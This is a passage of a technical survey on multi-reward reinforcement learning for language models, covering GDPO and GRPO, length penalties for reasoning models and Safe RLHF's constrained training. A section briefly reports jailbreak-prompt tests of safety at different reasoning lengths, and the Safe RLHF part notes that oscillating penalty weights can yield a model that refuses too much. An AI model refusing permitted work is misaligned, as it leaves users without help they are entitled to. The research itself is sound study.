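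In less symmetrical groups, GDPO does separate answers that are correct but long from those that are short but wrong. Suppose three of four answers are correct and two are short, with only one answer both correct and short. GRPO gives each of the other three an advantage of −0.58. GDPO gives −0.42 to the correct but long answers and −0.73 to the short but wrong one. The wrong answer gets a lower advantage because most of the group answered correctly, and the order would reverse if most answers were short and only half were correct. *GD²PO* (2026) raises a related objection, that GDPO still merges opposing advantages into a single number.

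### Results on tool calling and mathematics

Liu and colleagues trained models to call tools by writing requests to outside software in a required format. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3. They tested a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard and averaged the results over five training runs.

| Training | Average accuracy (%) | Correct format (%) |
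|---|---|---|
| None | 17.88 | 4.74 |
| GRPO | 30.18 | 76.33 |
| GRPO without division by the spread | 29.26 | 0 |
| GDPO | 32.81 | 80.66 |

GDPO's gains over GRPO were smaller on a 3-billion-parameter model, at 1.7 points for accuracy and 0.6 for format.

Dropping the division restores the lost information, since totals of 0 and 2 then produce twice the advantage of 0 and 1, but in this test the resulting model never produced the correct format. Liu and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. The difference in reward scales is another possible cause. The correctness reward has six times the range of the format reward, so it outweighs format in any group where both vary. Format can have the larger effect only in groups where correctness barely varies, and without the division those small differences are not amplified.

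In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), no longer dividing by the spread of the rewards improved both the quality and the diversity of the answers. The rewards came from a Bradley–Terry style reward model. Such scores are noisy and often nearly equal for responses to the same prompt, so dividing by their small spread mostly magnifies noise.

In their mathematics experiments, Liu and colleagues gave each response 1 point for a correct answer and 1 point for using at most 4,000 tokens. Each cell below shows accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), followed by the share of responses over the limit.

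| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% / 91.5% | 23.1% / 10.8% | 29.4% / 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% / 85.6% | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% / 71.3% | 54.6% / 2.5% | 56.9% / 0.1% |

GDPO beats GRPO on both measures for all three models, though every trained model is less accurate on AIME than it was before training. On easier tests, the accuracy results are mixed. The 7B model scores 0.2 and 0.5 points higher with GRPO than with GDPO on two of the other four tests.

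Other teams have had mixed results with GDPO. In *Two is better than one* (2026), accuracy stayed at its peak through training when each reward was normalized separately, but peaked early and then declined when the rewards were added before normalization. He et al. found that GDPO scored higher than GRPO on tool calling with a 1.5B model (33.8% vs. 32.6%) but lower with a 3B model (35.6% vs. 36.3%).

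The worst result for GDPO comes from Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*. They trained 4B and 8B Qwen3 base models on mathematics with rewards for accuracy and length. GDPO's average accuracy was 13.4% and 14.7% respectively, well below the untrained models' 25.8% and 33.3%, though nearly all of its responses met the length limit. Adding the rewards before normalizing gave 39.0% and 46.3%, and normalizing them separately without the batch step gave results within a percentage point of those.

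The collapse therefore seems to come from the batch step, or from how this team implemented it. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, had found that training sometimes failed to converge without the batch step. These results don't support treating GDPO as a safe default, though it may well be better than GRPO on some tasks.

### Changing the weights

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a developer who cares more about accuracy can simply lower the weight on length. They trained the 7B model with the correctness weight fixed at 1 and the length weight at 1, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. The share of AIME responses over the length limit was 2.1%, 2.5%, 2.3% and 4.9%, respectively, with GRPO, and 0.2%, 1.5%, 0.8% and 3.9% with GDPO. Even at a length weight of 0.25, both methods kept the share far below the untrained model's 85.6%.

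They attribute this to the policy learning the easier reward first, whatever the weights. In a run with the 1.5B model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 of the 500 training steps, and correctness fell at first. Among correct answers, any positive weight favours those that meet the limit, so the size of the weight matters only when the two goals conflict. Once every response in a group meets the limit, the length reward no longer varies and stops affecting the update.

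AIME accuracy under GRPO rose steadily from 50.2% to 53.3% as the length weight fell to 0.25. The effect under GDPO was smaller and less regular.

*Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, a July 2026 study of formal process descriptions, tested weights in the other direction by giving one of three goals three times the weight of each other goal. It used a method related to GRPO that adds the rewards and then normalizes within groups of four. The worst failure was a collapse in syntax quality, but the other goals also fared badly. For the Llama model, extra weight on pragmatic quality (how easy the description is to understand) lowered that score from 0.934 to 0.813, and extra weight on semantic quality (how faithful it is to the source text) lowered that score from 0.594 to 0.564. For the larger Qwen model, only the pragmatic weighting worked, raising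 the score from 0.923 to 0.946 while syntax fell from 0.888 to 0.812.

The research suggests that when one goal dominates the total reward, the ranking depends on variation in that goal alone. If the four samples barely differ on it, the advantages are mostly noise.

However, their results also vary a great deal for reasons unrelated to the weights. All of those models had first learned from example descriptions. When the researchers skipped that stage, the extra weight raised the score it targeted in five of six cases, compared with the same equal-weight set-up. They also ran equal weights through two implementations of the same formula. Without the example stage, the two Llama models scored 0.839 and 0.664 on syntax, though the runs should have been equivalent. The scores also cover only valid outputs, and the semantically weighted Llama model produced only 38 in 105 attempts. The study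 is good evidence that weights are unreliable controls, but not that extra weight generally backfires.

### Paying for brevity only when the answer is correct

If the policy learns the easy reward first, a developer can make that reward conditional on the hard one. Liu and colleagues changed the length reward so that only correct responses within the length limit earned it. BlueLM's length term follows the same principle.

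With equal weights and the plain reward, a short wrong answer and a long correct one both get a total of 1. With the conditional reward, the wrong answer gets 0, the long correct answer gets 1, and a short correct answer gets 2. A wrong answer can't outscore a correct one under the conditional reward, whatever positive weight is put on length.

The table shows AIME results for the 7B model under GDPO.

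| Length weight | Accuracy, plain reward (%) | Over the limit, plain reward (%) | Accuracy, conditional reward (%) | Over the limit, conditional reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.1 | 0.2 | 57.7 | 12.3 |
| 0.75 | 54.4 | 1.5 | 56.0 | 31.9 |
| 0.5 | 53.8 | 0.8 | 57.7 | 32.1 |
| 0.25 | 54.7 | 3.9 | 57.7 | 32.8 |

On AIME 2024, the conditional reward at equal weights raised accuracy by 4.6 points and the share of overlong responses by 12.1 points. The test has only 30 problems, so the accuracy gain amounts to between one and two problems. The resulting model was still more accurate than the untrained one and gave fewer overlong responses. Across five mathematics tests, average accuracy rose less, from 68.8% to 70.4%, while overlong responses rose from 0.2% to 4.9%.

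Liu and colleagues conclude that weights behave more predictably with the conditional reward. Their GRPO results support this, with the share of overlong responses rising from 29.2% to 38.3%, 43.8% and 51.2% as the weight fell. Under GDPO, nearly all of the change came with the first cut in weight, and accuracy did not improve. A developer who wanted 20% of responses over the limit would have to search between weights of 1 and 0.75.

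*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) applies a graded version of the same idea. It multiplies the length signal by the task reward, so the pressure to be brief is weak while the policy performs badly and grows as it improves.

### Weights that change during training

Another approach is to adjust the weights as the policy improves. Stage-aware dynamic weighting (SAW), proposed by He and colleagues, sets each goal's weight in proportion to its reward's coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation across the batch divided by the mean. For a yes-or-no reward that a fraction $p$ of responses earn, this equals $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. With two goals, one met by 90% of responses and the other by 10%, the coefficients are 0.33 and 3, so the harder goal receives 90% of the total weight.

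On tool calling, SAW raised the 1.5B model's accuracy from 32.6% to 33.5% with GRPO, and from 33.8% to 34.0% with GDPO. The 3B model gained 0.1 points with GRPO and 1.0 with GDPO. A language model also graded Reddit summaries out of 20 for quality and conciseness, and SAW raised the total score from 18.20 to 18.80 with GRPO and from 18.80 to 19.07 with GDPO. These gains are small, but SAW added less than 3% to the time per training step, whereas an alternative method that compares the goals' gradients added about 160% to 190%.

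Adding a constant to a reward changes its coefficient of variation, because it changes the mean but not the standard deviation. He and colleagues therefore subtract each reward's lowest possible value. A reward model fitted to comparisons has no lowest possible value, so the method needs a substitute, such as the lowest score in the batch.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, start from GDPO and multiply each reward's weight by the share of that reward's range that the policy has not yet achieved. If the format reward averages 0.9 out of 1 and the correctness reward averages 0.4, the multipliers are 0.1 and 0.6, so the weight of correctness relative to format becomes six times what it was. The method beat GDPO on correctness in 12 of 15 comparisons on mathematics tests, with one training run per set-up.

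Wang and colleagues note that an improvement that is possible on paper may not be achievable in practice. A goal that the policy cannot improve on, perhaps because its reward is faulty, keeps a high weight indefinitely. The method also does not guarantee that the policy keeps what it has already learned. The same concern applies to SAW, since both methods favour difficult goals, which may not be the ones that matter most to the developer. He and colleagues allow for fixed priorities by multiplying SAW's weights by them, but the exchange rate still shifts during training.

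Jiang, Song and their colleagues' own method weights each normalized reward by its standard deviation within the group. Those standard deviations cancel the ones in GDPO's denominators, which leaves

$$A = \frac{r_{\text{sum}} - \text{mean}(r_{\text{sum}})}{\sum_k w_k\,\text{std}(r_k)}$$

where $r_{\text{sum}}$ is the ordinary weighted sum of the rewards. Within a group, this ranks responses exactly as GRPO does on the sum, so the original exchange rate per unit survives. Only the size of the updates differs, and it shrinks when the goals conflict. Average accuracy was 42.2% for the 4B model and 47.5% for the 8B one, which is 3.2 and 1.2 points above GRPO on the summed rewards, and over 99% of responses met the length limit.

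All of these methods still apply one combined advantage to every token of a response, even if a reward depends on only a few tokens. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) directs each reward to the tokens that affect it. The policy recomputes the probabilities of the tokens in its response with and without the information that the automatic checker uses, and tokens whose probabilities change more receive more of that reward's advantage. A formatting error then mainly affects the advantages of the tokens responsible for the format. On database queries, tool calling and instructions with several constraints, the method learned faster and scored higher than the alternatives tested.

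## Length penalties for reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out its working, often thousands of tokens, before it answers. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, a correct answer gets the same reward after 50 tokens as after 2,000. Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, cite models that used more than 10,000 tokens on "What is 2 + 3?" because they kept retracing the same first steps. Every token takes computing time and delays the answer, so developers penalize length during training.

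### The main designs

The simplest design charges the same amount for every token:

$$r = r_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,\frac{\ell}{L_{\max}}$$

Here $r_{\text{task}}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\ell$ is the length of the response, and $L_{\max}$ is the longest response that training allows. At λ = 0.2, a full-length attempt loses 0.2 points, so it increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 20 percentage points compared with answering immediately. If the policy solves a problem 15% of the time at full length and never without working, it gets a higher expected reward by giving up immediately.

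Length-controlled policy optimization instead penalizes a response for missing a target length. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, ended each training prompt with an instruction to think for $n$ tokens, chose $n$ at random between 100 and 4,000, and used the reward $r_{\text{task}} - 0.0003\,|n - \ell|$, where $\ell$ is the actual length. Missing the target by 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.3. After training, the user sets the length in the prompt. Responses missed the requested length by an average of about 3% on mathematics tests and 20% to 40% on other subjects. A second version treats $n$ as a maximum. A wrong answer gets a reward of 0, a right answer exactly at the limit gets 0.5, and shorter right answers get up to 1. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training a commercial model on both versions in turn, with budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

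*DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses a cruder penalty, a cutoff. It gives zero reward to any response longer than 4,000 tokens, so a correct answer over the limit scores the same as a wrong one.

Arora and Zanette's design compares each right answer with the other right answers to the same prompt. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, write it as

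$$r = r_{\text{task}}\left(1 - \alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\ell - \text{mean}}{\text{std}}\right)\right)$$

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the right answers' lengths. At α = 0.2, a right answer of average length earns 0.9, and one that is a standard deviation longer earns 0.85. If every right answer to a hard problem takes about 12,000 tokens, that length costs no more than an average length on an easy problem.

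The adaptive length penalty (ALP), which Xiang and colleagues proposed, scales the cost by how often the policy solves the prompt:

$$r = r_{\text{task}} - \beta\,\ell\,\max\!\left(p, \tfrac{1}{G}\right)$$

Here $p$ is the share of the $G$ sampled answers that are right, and β is the penalty per token, not the KL coefficient. Because the penalty shrinks with the chance of success, the policy earns more reward by attempting a prompt it sometimes solves than by giving up, as long as $\beta\ell$ stays below 1. ALP roughly halved the token use of a 1.5-billion-parameter model without a significant loss of accuracy. The trained model used 5.35 times as many tokens on hard problems as on easy ones. The ratio was 2.41 before ALP training and 4.57 for a model trained with Arora and Zanette's penalty, which doesn't use the solve rate. The comparison is loose because these were released models with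 different training histories, but it suggests that scaling by solve rate accounts for only part of the adaptation to difficulty.

Leash adjusts the weight during training to reach a target average length $L_t$. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *LEASH*, scored answers +1 or −1 and used

$$r = \text{clip}\!\left(r_{\pm} - \lambda \max\!\left(0, \tfrac{\ell}{L_t} - 1\right),\, -1,\, 1\right)$$

where $r_{\pm}$ is the score for correctness. After each step, λ changes by a small multiple of the average of $\ell/L_t - 1$, which makes it a Lagrange multiplier. With a step size of 0.005 and answers averaging twice the target, λ takes 20 steps to rise from 0.1 to 0.2. Answers shorter than the target earn no bonus. The clipping also means that a wrong answer always scores −1, however long it is.

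The table compares this with a fixed λ on four mathematics tests. Changes are relative to the model before training.

| Model and target | Accuracy, fixed λ (points) | Tokens, fixed λ (%) | Accuracy, adaptive λ (points) | Tokens, adaptive λ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, 4,000 tokens | −1.6 | −57.8 | +0.8 | −62.7 |
| 4B, 12,000 tokens | −2.1 | −18.4 | −1.0 | −26.2 |
| 4B, 8,000 tokens | −5.7 | −38.3 | −5.5 | −38.4 |

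The adaptive weight helped at the looser 4B target and made almost no difference at the tighter one. With it, the developer doesn't have to search for λ, but someone still has to choose the target, and an overly tight target lowers accuracy whether the weight is adaptive or fixed.

### When every answer in a group is wrong

Under the linear cost, ALP and the exact-target reward, the length of a wrong answer affects its score. GRPO can turn this small effect into the entire training signal. *Order-Grad* (Parmas, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a linear cost with λ = 0.2 and a maximum of 3,072 tokens as its baseline. Suppose the policy answers a hard question four times under this reward and gets it wrong every time.

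| Length (tokens) | Reward without penalty | Reward with penalty | Advantage with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0 | −0.05 | +1.34 |
| 1,536 | 0 | −0.10 | +0.45 |
| 2,304 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.45 |
| 3,072 | 0 | −0.20 | −1.34 |

Without the penalty, all four advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from this question. With the penalty, training makes the shortest wrong answer more likely and the longest less likely. This effect is strong, since right answers in a group split evenly between right and wrong get an advantage of only 1. Lowering λ doesn't weaken the effect, just as it doesn't in a group where every answer is right.

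Groups in which every answer is wrong are common on hard tasks. If a policy solves a problem 20% of the time, four independent attempts all fail 41% of the time, and 16 attempts all fail 2.8% of the time. *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026) reports that 74% of groups had zero advantage when training on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. Only 17% of responses earned any reward, so at most 17% of groups were all correct and at least 57% were all wrong. A length penalty on every answer would have rewarded brevity in those all-wrong groups.

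This effect can reinforce itself, because a policy that reasons less fails more hard questions, which produces more all-wrong groups and more pressure to be short. Parmas and colleagues' baseline did collapse into short outputs and performed poorly. They attribute this to interference from the length penalty but don't report how many groups were all wrong, so the example above is a plausible but unproven explanation of their result.

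Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) followed a similar collapse over 1,200 training steps in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with 16 answers per prompt and a linear length penalty at λ = 0.3. The model started at 88.8% accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, with 5,553 tokens per answer. By step 400, accuracy had slipped only to 86.8% while answers had shortened to 3,279 tokens, so a team that stopped there would have reported a success. By step 1,200, accuracy had fallen to 68.0% and answers to 561 tokens.

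When every answer in a group is wrong, GRPO's division keeps the advantages the same size as the differences in length shrink. Lee and colleagues argue that these advantages grow without limit as the lengths converge, but the division caps an advantage at about 3.9 in a group of 16. Their test of smaller penalties on wrong answers is also hard to interpret. All of those runs collapsed, but the printed formula gives longer wrong answers a higher reward, the opposite of what the explanation requires. The run with the linear penalty is clearer evidence.

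ALP should be vulnerable too. Its minimum factor of $1/G$ keeps a length penalty on unsolved prompts, and GRPO's division cancels the factor because it is the same for the whole group. Xiang and colleagues reported no collapse, but they trained for only 100 steps. Nohara and colleagues ran ALP for up to 480 steps with a recipe based on DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong.

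Restricting the length reward to right answers, as in the GDPO experiments, removes the length signal from groups where every answer is wrong, but training can still fail. Lee and colleagues ran such a reward twice. One run ended at 84.4% accuracy with 2,255 tokens, and the other fell to 59.6% with 591. When nearly every answer in a group is right, length again decides the advantages among the right answers.

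Vollmer (2026), in *Think Twice*, found that a length reward of this kind punished long correct answers once more than two-thirds of a group was correct. For example, if a long correct answer earns 1 point, a short correct one 1.5 and a wrong one 0, and almost all the correct answers are short, the group's mean exceeds 1 once more than two-thirds of the answers are correct. A long correct answer then gets a negative advantage. Vollmer fixed this with a one-line clamp. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* instead tunes the penalty so that a correct answer of average length keeps a non-negative advantage, though this can fail when the whole group is correct.

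Other remedies adjust the length penalty according to the policy's accuracy. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes GRPO-λ, which applies the penalty only to prompts with a high share of right answers. Lee and colleagues' own method gives a brevity bonus only for right answers, raises it slowly while accuracy holds, and cuts it faster when accuracy drops. It finished at 88.4% accuracy with 2,134 tokens, the best balance in their comparison. However, they report only one run of this method, and their fixed bonus also looked stable in one of two runs.

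### Penalizing only the longest answers

Parmas and colleagues' alternative, OrderGrad, changes which answers count towards each goal. Ordinary training maximizes the average reward. OrderGrad takes sets of four answers to a prompt, ranks the answers in each set, and gives each rank a weight. In the length experiment, correctness counted only for the two best answers in a set, with a weight of 1. The length penalty applied only to the two longest, with a weight of 0.4 instead of the baseline's 0.2.

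The method computes an answer's advantage by averaging the score over all sets of four that include it, then subtracting the average over sets drawn from the other answers. An answer therefore gains from being shorter only in sets where it is one of the two longest. The shortest answers in a group gain nothing by shrinking further, whereas under the linear penalty each token removed raises the reward.

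With OrderGrad, responses became much shorter and the extremely long ones disappeared. The chance of at least one right answer in several attempts stayed close to that of a run without a length penalty. However, the result doesn't isolate the effect of ranking, because OrderGrad's advantages, as the paper defines them, also omit division by the group's standard deviation. Without that division, small differences in length would produce small updates in a group where every answer is wrong, and that alone could prevent much of the damage.

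### DLER and the case for a plain cutoff

Liu and colleagues, some of whom later developed GDPO, argue that models trained with earlier length penalties lost accuracy because of the optimizer, not the penalty formulas. They trained with only the length cutoff and traced the drop in accuracy to three problems.

With a tight limit, many answers are cut off and score zero, even if they would have been correct. This makes rewards noisier. The average reward variance within a prompt rose from 0.29 with a limit of 16,000 tokens to 0.40 with a limit of 4,000. Liu and colleagues argue that this noise biases the advantages when GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within each group. Dividing by the spread of the whole batch instead raised accuracy by about three points at a similar length.

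The policy also stopped exploring, partly because of GRPO's clipping rule. With a limit of 20%, a token's probability can rise from 50% to 60%, but a rare token's can rise only from 1% to 1.2%. Only about 1% of all tokens hit the upper limit, and these were often words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which open a new line of reasoning. Raising the limit let the policy keep learning from them.

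Finally, the policy learned nothing from many prompts. At the start of training, all 16 answers received zero reward for nearly half the prompts, mostly because every answer was too long. Later, all 16 received full reward for close to 40% of prompts. Liu and colleagues dropped both kinds of prompt and sampled replacements. Without this step, answers settled at around 2,000 tokens, half the limit.

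The averages below cover five mathematics and science tests. The Nemotron model had a limit of 6,000 tokens.

| Model | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 51.7 | 56.7 | 10,499 | 2,466 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 68.0 | 69.7 | 7,747 | 2,405 |
| Nemotron-8B | 73.4 | 73.4 | 5,996 | 2,735 |

These large reductions make repeated sampling practical. The trained 7B model took 85 seconds on average to produce 256 answers to a question, while the original took 93 seconds to produce one. But the accuracy gains were measured against models without the extra mathematics training, so they can't be attributed to shorter answers. Some of the reduction in length may also be possible without a penalty. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, training on correctness alone cut tokens by 26% with no loss of accuracy.

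Nemotron's average stayed the same, but its score on the 2024 AIME fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to public training data that was too weak for the model. They recovered the loss by taking the largest quarter of the parameter changes, scaling them down by 30%, and adding only those to the original model. The merged model scored 66.7% and still used 46% fewer tokens than the original.

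When they ran other length penalties with the same recipe, including the maximum-length reward from *L1*, none gave both shorter and more accurate answers than the cutoff. The penalties fell at different points on the same trade-off curve between length and accuracy. Training with the cutoff also takes less compute, because generation can stop at the limit. The comparison is good evidence that the optimizer matters a great deal, at least for the 7B model they tested. The penalty formula still matters, because a cutoff gives wrong answers zero reward whatever their length, which avoids the worst fault of a linear penalty.

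### How accuracy changes with length

At some lengths, a penalty may shorten responses without lowering accuracy. Nohara and colleagues trained three models of 1.5, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters at many penalty strengths. On the 1.5B model, they compared ALP, Arora and Zanette's penalty, two versions of training without a length penalty, and DRPO, which gives shorter right answers more weight but never a negative signal. On the other two models, they compared ALP with one unpenalized version. They tested all three models on mathematics and also tested the 1.5B model on code.

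In many of these settings, accuracy rose with average length, peaked, and then levelled off or fell. The pattern was clearest for the 4B model on the 2024 AIME. With ALP, the model reached 24.7% at about 6,600 tokens, while the unpenalized version reached 19.5% at more than 12,000. The pattern was weaker for the 1.7B model, where training without a penalty matched or slightly beat the best ALP run.

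To find out why, the researchers sampled many answers to each problem and looked at the most common one. As responses got longer, the most common answer was right on more problems, even after the accuracy of single answers had stopped improving, but individual answers varied more. Suppose 40% of samples give the right answer and the other 60% are spread over dozens of wrong ones. Most samples are wrong, but a majority vote still picks the right answer. A developer who serves one answer per question therefore does best near the length where single-answer accuracy peaks, while one who takes a majority vote may still gain from longer reasoning.

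The curves compare separately trained policies, so they don't show that shortening a given model's answers would improve those answers. The best penalty strength differed between methods and models, so a developer still has to search for it.

### Training for safety and length together

Almost all of this work measures accuracy in mathematics or code. In *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models*, Balaji, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewarded safety instead of correctness. They took 1.5B and 8B models already trained with length-controlled policy optimization and trained them further on SafeChain, a set of safety prompts with written-out reasoning. Each prompt included a target length of up to 4,000 tokens. The reward combined the length penalty with a safety verdict from Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies responses as safe or unsafe.

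They then tested 60 jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving harmful answers, at targets of 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 3,600 tokens. The share of safe responses rose with reasoning length. In one reported comparison, it was only 40% at 512 tokens. Since the target is part of the prompt, a user who asks for brief reasoning may also get less safe responses.

The study doesn't report the weights for the two rewards and has no run with the safety reward alone, so it can't show how much the length penalty reduced safety. It also used Llama Guard 3 both to train and to grade the models, which may inflate the results.

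### Charging some tokens more than others

All the penalties so far depend on the length of the whole response, so a useful check raises the penalty as much as a pointless repetition of the same length. Several groups in 2026 tried to distinguish the two.

Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, use the policy's own confidence to identify the core of the reasoning, which they take to be stretches of tokens with high probability relative to the rest of the response. When a correct response exceeds its length budget, one version of the method lowers the advantage of tokens outside this core. Wrong responses keep their ordinary advantages. An 8B Qwen model's responses shortened from 6,252 to 2,313 tokens, and its accuracy rose from 61.9% to 68.3%. A 1.5B model's responses shortened from 4,741 to 1,993 tokens, but its accuracy fell from 59.6%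 to 55.9%. The tests cut off every response at 8,192 tokens, which puts the original models at a disadvantage because their responses are longer, so part of the 8B model's accuracy gain may come from finishing within the limit.

This approach is in tension with DLER, which is designed to preserve improbable words like "Wait". In one reasoning trace that Zeng and colleagues examined, the early uses of "Wait" had above-average confidence and led to useful corrections, while later ones had very low confidence and reopened settled steps. One trace is weak evidence that this pattern holds generally, but if it does, the two methods preserve different uses of the same word.

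In *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning*, Chen, Zhou and Hu (2026) use a small text classifier to label each chunk of reasoning as setting up the problem, carrying out a calculation or revising the approach. A chunk can have several labels. Their baseline, DECS, already penalizes individual tokens and is designed to spare the reasoning needed to reach the answer. In right answers, they cut this penalty by 10% on chunks that only set up the problem and raise it by 10% on chunks with an exactly repeated sentence.

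Across five pairs of training runs, this method shortened responses by 3.1%, from 7,188 tokens to 6,963, with accuracy unchanged at 62.07%. The share of problems with at least one right answer in 16 attempts rose from 86.1% to 87.7%. Penalizing repetition alone barely shortened responses. The improvement is real but small compared with the reductions of 50% or more that whole-response penalties had already achieved on similar models.

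In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to predict, at every token, how much of the response remains. So far they have used it to steer length while a model generates text. They suggest a training algorithm could also use it to identify which tokens lead to long answers, but they leave that experiment to future work.

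## Treating safety as a constraint with an adjustable weight

With a fixed λ, a developer has to decide how much helpfulness offsets one unit of harm. In constrained training, the developer decides how much harm to allow, and the algorithm searches for a λ that keeps the policy within that limit. Leash does this for length, with a target number of tokens. For safety, the approach dates back to Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2023), which later methods usually use as their baseline.

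A limit also avoids the scale problem that fixed weights have. If a new reward model gives larger scores, training raises λ until the policy meets the same limit. But the limit needs a harm scale with a meaningful zero, which ordinary comparisons don't provide.

### A cost model with a zero point

Dai and colleagues followed the annotation method that *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used for a large safety dataset. Annotators check each answer against 14 categories of harm, such as hate speech and financial crime, and label it safe only if it poses no risk in any of them. They then rank the answers to each question separately for harmlessness and helpfulness.

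The cost model learns from both the labels and the harmlessness rankings. For a pair in which $y_w$ is the more harmful response, its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\big)\;-\;\log\sigma\big(s_w C(y_w)\big)\;-\;\log\sigma\big(s_l C(y_l)\big)$$

where $s$ is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, applied to harm, and it sets the gaps between costs. The other two terms push unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it. They amount to comparing every response with an imaginary borderline response whose cost is exactly zero. A cost of −3 therefore means a predicted 95% chance that annotators would find the borderline response more harmful.

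In the three rounds of Safe RLHF, the cost models gave 96%, 85% and 86% of test responses a cost with the correct sign, and they ranked about three-quarters of pairs correctly. Disagreement between annotators makes much higher accuracy unlikely. In BeaverTails, annotators agreed on 82% of safety labels but only 61% of harmlessness rankings.

### The multiplier and its updates

Ideally, every response would cost zero or less. Dai and colleagues considered this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead:

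$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C = \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0$$

Setting $d = 3$ requires an average cost of −3 or lower. The Lagrangian method turns this into a problem without a constraint:

$$\min_\pi \max_{\lambda\ge 0}\; \big[-\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] + \lambda J_C\big]$$

Training alternates between two updates. The first updates the policy to maximize $R - \lambda C$ with λ held fixed. The second maximizes over λ, which raises λ while the average cost exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise.

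1. Sample responses, score them with both models, and update the policy using the reward advantage minus λ times the cost advantage, all divided by $1+\lambda$.
2. Update the multiplier with $\ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \alpha\lambda_k J_C$, where α is a step size and a moving average of recent costs supplies the estimate of $J_C$.

Dividing by $1+\lambda$ keeps the updates from growing with $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$, reward and cost count equally, and at $\lambda = 1.5$, cost has 60% of the weight.

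The trace below uses the settings from the third round (a limit of −3, a starting λ of 1 and α = 0.04) with made-up average costs.

| Step | Average cost | Excess over the limit | λ after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1.41 |
| 3 | −2 | 1 | 1.50 |
| 4 | −3 | 0 | 1.50 |
| 5 | −5 | −2 | 1.33 |
| 6 | −5 | −2 | 1.19 |

At step 4, the policy meets the limit exactly, but λ is at its peak, so the policy can keep becoming more cautious and overshoot, as it does at step 5. λ then falls, which weakens the penalty on harmful responses, and the cycle can repeat. A developer who stops training at the wrong moment gets a model that refuses too much or one that exceeds the limit.

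*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses this problem. Developers normally release the last model from training, so a guarantee about the average over all training steps is of little use. The paper applies an "optimistic" update, which extrapolates from recent gradients and generally damps such cycles. It proves that the last policy converges to an optimal one if training can choose any distribution over responses. For a network with adjustable parameters, it proves only that the last policy gets close to an optimum.

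λ can also run away. Its growth accelerates as it rises, because each step in $\ln\lambda$ is proportional to λ itself. If the average cost in the trace had stayed at 2, λ would have passed 6 after five steps and reached about 22 after six. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses Safe RLHF's objective as a test case, keeps the multiplier below a fixed maximum. The drawback of a cap is that the policy may never meet a limit that needs a higher λ.

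Constrained training still trades reward against safety, at a rate determined by the limit. If λ settles at 1.5, loosening the limit by 0.1 would gain about 0.15 points of reward at the same distance from the reference model. A developer who thinks the limit sacrifices too much reward can loosen it.

### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following model. In each of three rounds, they collected new responses and labels, trained new reward and cost models, and ran the constrained training. From the second round on, they also wrote prompts to attack the latest model. On the evaluation prompts, crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's.

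In human comparisons, the model's Elo rating, a score based on head-to-head results, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. These gains correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons with the original model, respectively.

To test whether the adjustable weight mattered, the team also trained models with fixed weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 compared these models' answers with Alpaca-7B's. Training favoured helpfulness too heavily at the two lowest weights and harmlessness too heavily at the three highest. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but improved the model less than Safe RLHF did.

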